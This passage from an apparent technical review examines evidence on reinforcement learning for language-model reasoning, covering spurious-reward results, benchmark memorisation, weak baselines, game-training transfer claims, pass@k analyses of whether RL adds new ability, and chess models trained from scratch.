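The last explanation sounds the least likely, but Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found strong evidence for it. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Change on MATH-500 |
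|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The bad rewards mostly failed to improve models from other families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, usually stayed level or got worse. The bad rewards also did little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The correct reward had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

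Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it can't run. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training on bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, that increase would have raised the score by only 8 points, and using code every time would have raised it by 11.5. So the coin-toss reward must also have made the answers themselves more accurate.

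It is still unclear how rewards set by coin toss can train a model, since their advantages average to zero. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has risen or fallen by a set proportion, often 20%. A token that starts at 50% can reach either limit, but one that starts at 85% cannot reach its upper limit of 102%. Only the lower limit affects it, so random updates push it upwards on average. Training would then strengthen whatever the model already tended to do.

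Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tokens, and switching it off often improved the results. They also saw gains from random rewards in other models, including a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable.

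They suggest that strong models benefit because more of the attempts that a coin toss rewards are correct. But by their own formula, random rewards give correct attempts no advantage on average. If 12 of 16 attempts are correct, an accurate checker gives the correct ones a combined advantage of 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3, before dividing by the standard deviation. The average loss of that advantage under random rewards is 12 × 4/16, which is also 3. A model's strength may explain why training is steadier, but it doesn't explain where the improvement comes from.

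### Questions the model has seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame memorised test questions. They gave models the first part of each question and asked them to complete it. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 word for word and gave the correct answer, 7.

Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500 questions and 20% of 2024 AIME questions. It reproduced none from the 2025 AIME or another new benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the rest exactly for 3.8% of MATH-500 questions.

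The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data, such as long expressions with fractions and cubes. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, which examines the internals of Qwen models, also concludes that spurious rewards lead the models to recall memorized answers.

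This matters for training on games because SPIRAL and *GameSmith* both tested Qwen3 models on MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3. A memorised question raises the score both before and after training, so it distorts the comparison only if training makes the answer easier to retrieve, which could happen if the model learns to finish its answers properly.

Memorisation isn't the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo 2 with random rewards and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Versions from the main stage of pretraining improved little. Versions from mid-training, the next stage, which uses a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text, sometimes improved greatly. In one set of 16 runs, the best rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The average gain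 was only 4.5 points, however, so that one run accounted for about 66 of the 72 points gained across all 16. A single run could easily have shown either no effect or a very large one.

They also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The random tokens gave the model no question to remember and no right answer to be rewarded for, so training may mainly have reinforced following the instruction to show its reasoning and put a number on a marked last line. Mao and colleagues describe the effect more broadly, saying that training brings out abilities the model couldn't yet use reliably.

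Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. We don't need to settle it for game training. If random tokens and random rewards can improve a model's arithmetic, better arithmetic after playing games isn't evidence that the model learned it from the games.

### Baselines that were too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised evaluations of the same models. In most of the papers, the starting scores were much too low. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. Likely causes included the wrong prompt format, a program that misread answers, unsuitable sampling settings and a short limit on output. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because some of the official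 scores used worked examples in the prompt and the RL papers did not. But worked examples require no training, so a method meant to improve reasoning should beat them.

In their own tests, Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard markers around each message, substantially lowered the scores of Qwen's base models, which had never been trained on it. Much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the score the model already had without the template.

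*Spurious Rewards* also reports that, without any training, a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. That is nearly as much as training with the coin-toss reward added.

### Snake against mathematics

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) make one of the boldest claims that gains from games carry over to other reasoning. They used their method, ViGaL, to train the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two games. In Snake, the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In the other game, it saw two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After training, it averaged 50.6% on three benchmarks of mathematics with pictures, compared with 50.1% for MM-Eureka, which started from the same model and was trained on mathematics.

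The untrained model scored 47.7%, so the gains were 2.9 and 2.4 points. ViGaL was ahead on two of the three benchmarks and behind on the third. The two models effectively tied, which is still surprising because one of them was trained only on games.

The paper also reports that ViGaL leads MM-Eureka by 28.7 points in geometry, which is almost certainly misleading. The lead comes from a single benchmark, Geometry3K, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the untrained model 45.6%. On the other geometry benchmark, MM-Eureka improved from 44.0% to 53.1% and beat ViGaL. Mathematics training is unlikely to have helped on one geometry benchmark and hurt so much on the other, so the marking program probably failed to parse MM-Eureka's answers on Geometry3K.

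In a valuable control, Xie and colleagues trained on Snake with random moves marked as correct. The mathematics average was 47.5%, slightly below the untrained model's, so an arbitrary reward would not have produced ViGaL's gain.

But the Snake prompts also contained hints written by GPT-4o, such as advice to find the nearest apple by calculating distances on the grid. Training on Snake raised the mathematics average from 47.7% to 49.4% with the hints, but only to 48.0% without them. Most of this small gain therefore depended on the hints, which added some mathematics to the game. The hints also made the model's responses longer, as did several other changes that raised its scores, so longer responses may explain part of the gain.

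Snake training helped much more on questions about counting and arithmetic with blocks in 3D scenes, raising the average from 54.9% to 80.4% even without the hints, while random labels gave 55.4%. These questions are closer to the game, since both involve keeping track of objects in a picture.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, made a more even comparison. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same settings, on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. They then tested each copy on 3,100 REASONING GYM problems:

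| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Training on games led training on mathematics by 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of test problems, but not for variation between training runs. Games also provided more variety, since each mathematics problem would have come up about 32 times with these settings, while a game can start from a new position each time. REASONING GYM itself includes games. On MathArena, which uses recent mathematics competitions, the changes were inconclusive.

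### Rewarding reasoning that looks transferable

A model can win at poker with rules of thumb that are useless elsewhere. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore try to favour reasoning that could apply to other subjects. They start with SPIRAL's three games and its advantage, A, and have GPT-4 read a sample of the games. The new advantage is

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The first score, φ, measures how abstract the reasoning is. GPT-4 gives 0, 0.5 or 1 each for using general concepts (weight 0.35), having a clear structure (0.35) and appealing to general principles (0.30). The second score, ψ, measures how the reasoning develops during the game. GPT-4 gives −1, 0 or 1 each for getting deeper (weight 0.35), adapting to the opponent (0.25) and building on earlier conclusions (0.40).

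Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.8. GPT-4 scores the reasoning behind it 1 for concepts, 0.5 for structure and 0 for principles, so φ is 0.525. It also scores the reasoning 1 for depth, 0 for adapting and 1 for coherence, so ψ is 0.75. The new advantage is 0.8 × 0.525 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.57.

Multiplying the advantage by φ also scales the penalty for a loss. If a loss has an advantage of −1.2, fully abstract reasoning gets the whole penalty, while reasoning with a φ of 0 gets no penalty from the result. If abstract reasoning wins no more often than any other kind, its larger rewards and larger penalties cancel out. So φ makes the model learn more from games in which its reasoning was abstract, but it doesn't directly make the reasoning more abstract. Only ψ directly rewards how the reasoning reads.

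STRATAGEM reintroduces a subjective score into a game that already has a reliable checker, but it limits the harm this can do. The abstraction score can't turn a loss into a win, and ψ can't add or subtract more than 0.2. In a draw, though, A may be close to zero, in which case nearly all of the signal comes from GPT-4's scoring.

Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash rescore about 200 of the games that GPT-4 had scored, and the three models agreed fairly well, with kappas between 0.61 and 0.71. This shows that their scores depended on similar features of the text, but not that those features help with mathematics. All three models could be giving too much credit for a phrase such as "expected value". A direct test would be to shuffle GPT-4's scores among the games and train again. If the benchmark gains remained, GPT-4's judgements would not have caused them.

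With Qwen3-4B-Base, STRATAGEM scored 76% on MATH-500, 5 points more than SPIRAL in the same set-up. Its score on the 2024 AIME doubled from 10% to 20%, but with only 30 questions, that is a gain of about three correct answers.

### How large the error is

If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The AIME has 30 questions. At 20% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/30) = 0.073, or about 7 points. The model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%.

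STRATAGEM's score rose from three correct answers out of 30 to six. The strongest evidence for a real gain would be if the trained model solved the original three questions and three more. Even then, if two equally good models disagreed on three questions, all three would favour the same model a quarter of the time. Asking the same 30 questions repeatedly reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which questions the test includes. Getting the standard error down to 2 percentage points at 20% accuracy takes about 400 questions.

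### A test protocol

A study that wants to show transfer from games should do the following:

1. **Tune the baseline.** Try several prompts on the untrained model, with and without the chat template and worked examples, and choose the best using separate questions. Give both models the same output limit, and report how much each writes.
2. **Train a format-only control.** Use the same games and prompts, but reward only correct formatting. A second control with random results would show whether the outcome of the game matters.
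3. **Train on equal tokens of non-game data.** Otherwise the gain may come from extra practice at reasoning of any kind.
4. **Use several model families**, including at least one besides Qwen.
5. **Use fresh benchmarks**, with questions that are newer than the model or that a program has just generated.
6. **Repeat the training**, and report the average and spread of all runs instead of the best one.

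None of the main studies does all of this. The table gives the most important point about each:

| Study | Judged by the protocol |
|---|---|
| SPIRAL | It tested several families, but only base models gained much |
| Molfetta and colleagues | A control bot that did no search produced most of the mathematics gain |
| Sim2Reason | All five models improved, but all were Qwen models |
| Game-RL | Four models improved on outside benchmarks, but only by 1.0 to 2.3 points |
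| *GameSmith* | Games beat equal amounts of non-game text on three models and lost clearly on Mistral-Nemo |
| ViGaL | Random labels removed the gain, but it used one model and depended on hints |
| STRATAGEM | It used one model family, and its largest gains were a few questions |
| *GlyphBench* | It compared games with mathematics under equal settings, but on one model |

The best-supported claim is that training on games can improve some reasoning outside those games. ViGaL's random-label control, the *GlyphBench* comparison, and the small but consistent gains in Game-RL all support it. The effect is largest on tasks that resemble the games.

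The evidence does not establish that training on games improves mathematical reasoning more than training on mathematics does. ViGaL's lead is half a point, and *GlyphBench* found its clear lead on general puzzles. The large gains in base models are also weak evidence of transfer, because much of the improvement could come from learning to present an answer. Nobody has yet separated the transfer of abstract reasoning from the other effects of training.

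Most of these studies used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Frontier models can already format answers correctly, so any gain from learning the format would disappear. A gain in reasoning might remain, but detecting it would take harder and larger tests.

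## Whether training adds new ability

A model may score higher after training only because it has become reliable at problems it already solved once in twenty attempts. A developer who has a checker can get some of that reliability without training by letting the original model try many times and keeping an answer that passes.

### Counting many attempts

To tell the two kinds of improvement apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

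pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score on a benchmark is the average of this over its problems. Imagine a base model (the model before training) with a p of 5% on every problem, and a trained model with a p of 90% on half the problems and 0 on the rest:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model does nine times better when each model gets one attempt per problem. With fourteen or more attempts, the base model does better because it can still solve each problem occasionally, while the trained model has lost the ability to solve half of them.

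In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n attempts and count the c correct ones. They then estimate pass@k as the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two correct attempts out of 256 give a pass@128 of 75%.

### The case that training adds nothing new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossing curves like these in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with few attempts, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to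 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

A base model given hundreds of attempts can sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. On the school mathematics set GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Programs that must pass many unit tests are very hard to guess, and the curves crossed on those tasks too.

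The base model could solve nearly all of the 2024 AIME problems that the trained model could solve. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

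By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k, so the test can detect an expansion of ability when one occurs.

This is good evidence that the usual training mostly improves reliability. It is weaker evidence for Yue and colleagues' further claim that the base model limits what training can reach. A model's pass@256 score can fall even when it learns to solve new problems, for example if it gains ten and loses twelve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some the base model hadn't solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but losses among the other problems increasingly cancelled out these gains.

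### Longer training and harder problems

One reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that prolonged RL expands the set of problems a model can solve. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yang compared 20 released RL models, including ProRL v2, a later version of the ProRL model, with their starting models. The starting models all wrote long reasoning before RL.

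Yang split each gain into three parts. *Finishing* means giving an answer before the token limit, and *reliability* means being right once finished. *Reach* is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, minus the same quantity with the models swapped. Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on all four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that at first only a trained model had solved, and confirmed this for only five. For most of the others, the starting model found the answer when given more attempts.

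ProRL v2's gain in physics came entirely from finishing answers within its 8,000-token training limit. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps had almost no correlation with a stricter measure of reach. But Yang's definition excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once. Counting those problems as unsolved by the starting model raises ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. The case for prolonged training therefore depends partly on whether running out of tokens counts as a failure of ability.

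Another reply is that a model learns nothing from ordinary RL on the problems that matter most here, because the advantages are all zero when every attempt in a group fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first measured how many attempts a model needed for each problem. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond its limit and continued with GRPO. Three such rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) also reports pass@k gains at every k up to 256 on AIME problems, after teacher-guided training on 128 problems that the model couldn't solve.

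Both methods bring in knowledge from a teacher, so they don't show what RL can do alone. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* tests this more cleanly by training only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, which raised pass@256 above the base model's. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem fails eight times in a row 92% of the time, so it may still be able to solve such problems.

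### A trained model that led at every k

The clearest counterexample comes from a task unfamiliar to most language models. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal Lean specifications that state exactly what a program's correct outputs are. They fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on examples and then applied RL. On 300 test problems, RL raised the single-attempt success rate from 18.7% to 65.7%.

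The trained model also scored higher than the fine-tuned model it started from at every number of attempts. It reached 88.2% with eight attempts and 96.3% with the most attempts it was given, while the starting model reached 85.7% with 256. Within 256 attempts, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved one that the trained model did not.

Each doubling of attempts helped the starting model less, with the last two adding 4.3 and 2.7 points. More attempts would probably have closed part of the gap, but if gains kept shrinking at that rate, the starting model would level off below 96.3%. Language models judged part of each answer and may have made errors. However, experts confirmed 90 of 100 accepted answers, so false passes are unlikely to explain a difference of 33 problems to one.

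Two features of this experiment may explain why it came out differently. First, the reward gave partial credit for getting further through a series of checks. In 37% of the groups of specification attempts, no attempt passed, so the model would have learned nothing from them with a 0-or-1 reward. With partial credit, scores differed in 87.9% of those groups. Second, the task was fairly new to the model. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 14.3% of the problems within four attempts. Pretrained models are already trained on a lot of mathematics, so RL on mathematics may have less to add.

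The comparison starts from a fine-tuned model rather than the raw base model, so it shows that RL can add to what fine-tuning taught. This refutes the claim that RL never expands what a model can solve in a realistic number of attempts.

### Losing the borderline problems

None of this explains why large-k scores so often fall. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes this to problems that the base model rarely solves, with success rates between about 0.2% and 10%.

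Many groups of attempts at borderline problems contain no success, so they don't change the model directly. But all problems share one network, so updates from easier problems make the model favour its usual approaches more strongly. A rare correct approach to a borderline problem can then disappear before training rewards it.

Zhou tested a remedy called base anchoring. The base model first attempts each problem eight times. If it never succeeds, training replaces the reward on that problem with a penalty for moving away from the base model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems:

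| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

GRPO's overall loss at 256 attempts is under one point, but a separate study of 3,000 problems found much larger losses on borderline ones. GRPO lost an average of 654 borderline problems that the base model had solved, and anchoring cut this to 91. These counts warrant some caution because the paper elsewhere gives only 201 lost problems across all difficulty levels, so the two counts can't cover the same set. The evidence also comes from one model family.

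Other experiments suggest that the model chooses certain approaches less often after training but can still carry them out. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that in the number game Countdown, nearly all the narrowing in the model's range of solutions happened in its opening choice. Intervening on that choice restored up to 38% of the lost range without lowering the model's single-attempt score.

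In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of tokens. The base model's score for one attempt rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. Running two models for every token wastes compute, but the result shows that improving accuracy on a single attempt doesn't have to cause an equal loss in the range of problems solved over many attempts.

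### A theorem about the trade-off

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that some trade-off is unavoidable. In Liu's mathematical model, the policy chooses among a fixed set of strategies that it uses for all problems, and training changes only how often it chooses each one:

new weight of strategy j ∝ old weight × e^(τ·f)

Here f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems, and τ measures how far training has gone. The weights must add up to 1, so one strategy's weight can rise only if another's falls.

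The main theorem assumes *exclusive specialisation*, meaning that each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves. Under that assumption, any update that raises the score for one attempt must make at least one problem less likely to be solved. For example, suppose strategy A solves 60% of problems and strategy B solves the other 40%. A model that uses A 60% of the time and B the rest scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% with one attempt. If training raises A's share to 90%, the score rises to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. But the score with ten attempts falls from 99.8% to 86%, because the model now tries B only 10% of the time.

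A loss on one problem isn't enough to make the curves cross, so Liu also assumes *fine coverage*, which means that only strategies with below-average success rates, such as B in the example, can solve the hardest problems. Training then weakens those strategies, so the base model must outperform the trained model at a large enough k.

Neither assumption always holds. If one strategy solves everything that the others solve, the model can switch to it and lose nothing. Even when each strategy is the best one for some problem, a strategy that does well across problems can sometimes replace the others without loss. A more basic limitation is that each strategy's success rate is fixed in the analysis, so the model can't get better at carrying out a strategy or learn a new one. Liu's conclusion that RL "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore depends on assuming that training can't add new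 skills. In both the Lean specifications and the anchored GRPO run, scores rose with one attempt and with 256.

### Chess models trained from the beginning

It is hard to find out what RL adds to an ordinary language model, because nobody knows exactly what its pretraining contained. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch. The models read and write only chess moves, each encoded as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81.

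Training had three stages:

1. The models learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess.
2. They learned to write reasoning traces. To make a trace, a program sampled several continuations from a pretrained model, merged those with the same opening moves into a tree, and wrote out the branches one after another. The correct solution followed.
3. They trained with GRPO on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

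The researchers ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts human moves, was an excellent guide to its later puzzle score. The rank correlation was 0.93 at small amounts of RL and 0.99 at large amounts. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Both findings fit one formula:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

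C is the amount of compute used for RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. It grows with the number of training tokens and slightly with model size.

As in the language-model studies, RL helped much more when models had one attempt than when they had many. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed almost flat or fell slightly, and extra pretraining often raised it more than extra RL did.

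Shen and colleagues could investigate what produced these scores because they could compute the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely. The first of these effects on hard puzzles raises pass@k and the second lowers it, which helps explain why it barely changed.

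A move with a probability just under 5% isn't really new, since 64 attempts would nearly always include it. But a puzzle may need several such moves in a row. If a model gives each of three correct moves a 5% chance, it solves the puzzle about once in 8,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is about 3%. Raising each chance to 50% lets it solve the puzzle one time in eight. Before that increase, the solution was out of reach in practice even though the model could already find each move. Much of the dispute over "new" ability comes from this difference between single moves and whole solutions.

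The reasoning traces also improved. The models proposed better moves, predicted better replies and considered more alternatives at each point. They didn't look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves. Rewarding complete solutions seems to have improved their choice of candidate moves faster than their ability to calculate deeply.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and mathematics problems. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster. The researchers tested only one model size and measured only single-attempt scores, so the results support the formula for pretraining but not the findings about individual moves.

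### Why AlphaZero could start from nothing

AlphaZero didn't depend on pretraining in this way. It started from random moves and became stronger than any human player. Shen and colleagues point to two differences. Language models choose from an enormous number of possible outputs, and a random output would almost never earn a reward.

Chess illustrates the first difference. AlphaZero chose among the legal moves, usually a few dozen, so even random play would quite often find the best one. A network that writes each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81 would produce a particular move by chance about once in 43 million (81⁴) attempts. For a particular ten-token answer and an ordinary vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance is one in 10⁵⁰. Pretraining makes RL possible by concentrating the model's probability on text that makes sense.

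AlphaZero also found rewards much more easily than R1-Zero, because its opponent was always as weak as it was, and its search gave it better moves to imitate even in games it lost. R1-Zero had neither advantage, since its mathematics problems didn't get easier when the model was weak, and it didn't get a better answer to imitate when it was wrong.

Self-play alone doesn't remove the difference. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes its own programming problems. The trained models beat their base models at small k and fell behind at large k, although the drop was not statistically significant. These models still learned only from their own attempts. Chess-playing language models have also needed a good start, as QUEEN relied on a chess network that already played well.

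### Where to spend effort

The chess results suggest that a weak model benefits more from further pretraining than from RL. Starting RL early saved compute, but this didn't make up for the weaker starting model. RL's best share of compute grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The fitted formula gives 20% to 28% for models of 50 to 680 million parameters. These percentages may not apply to large language models, but RL probably depends on a good starting model there too.

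The best use of further training depends on how people will use the model. If they will see only one answer, ordinary RL is worthwhile even if pass@256 falls. If a checker is available and the model can make many attempts, as in proof search, the breadth of its solutions matters more, so more pretraining, distillation or base anchoring may help more than another thousand steps of GRPO.

New tasks are the best option when the aim is new ability, and developers can choose them by looking at the base model's attempts. They can leave out problems that the model nearly always solves, since *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that training on problems with higher success rates could cause larger falls in pass@256. Problems that the model sometimes solves suit ordinary RL. If every attempt fails, developers can try more attempts, partial credit or a few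 worked solutions, but they shouldn't assume that the model can't solve the problem, because even 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 4.5%.
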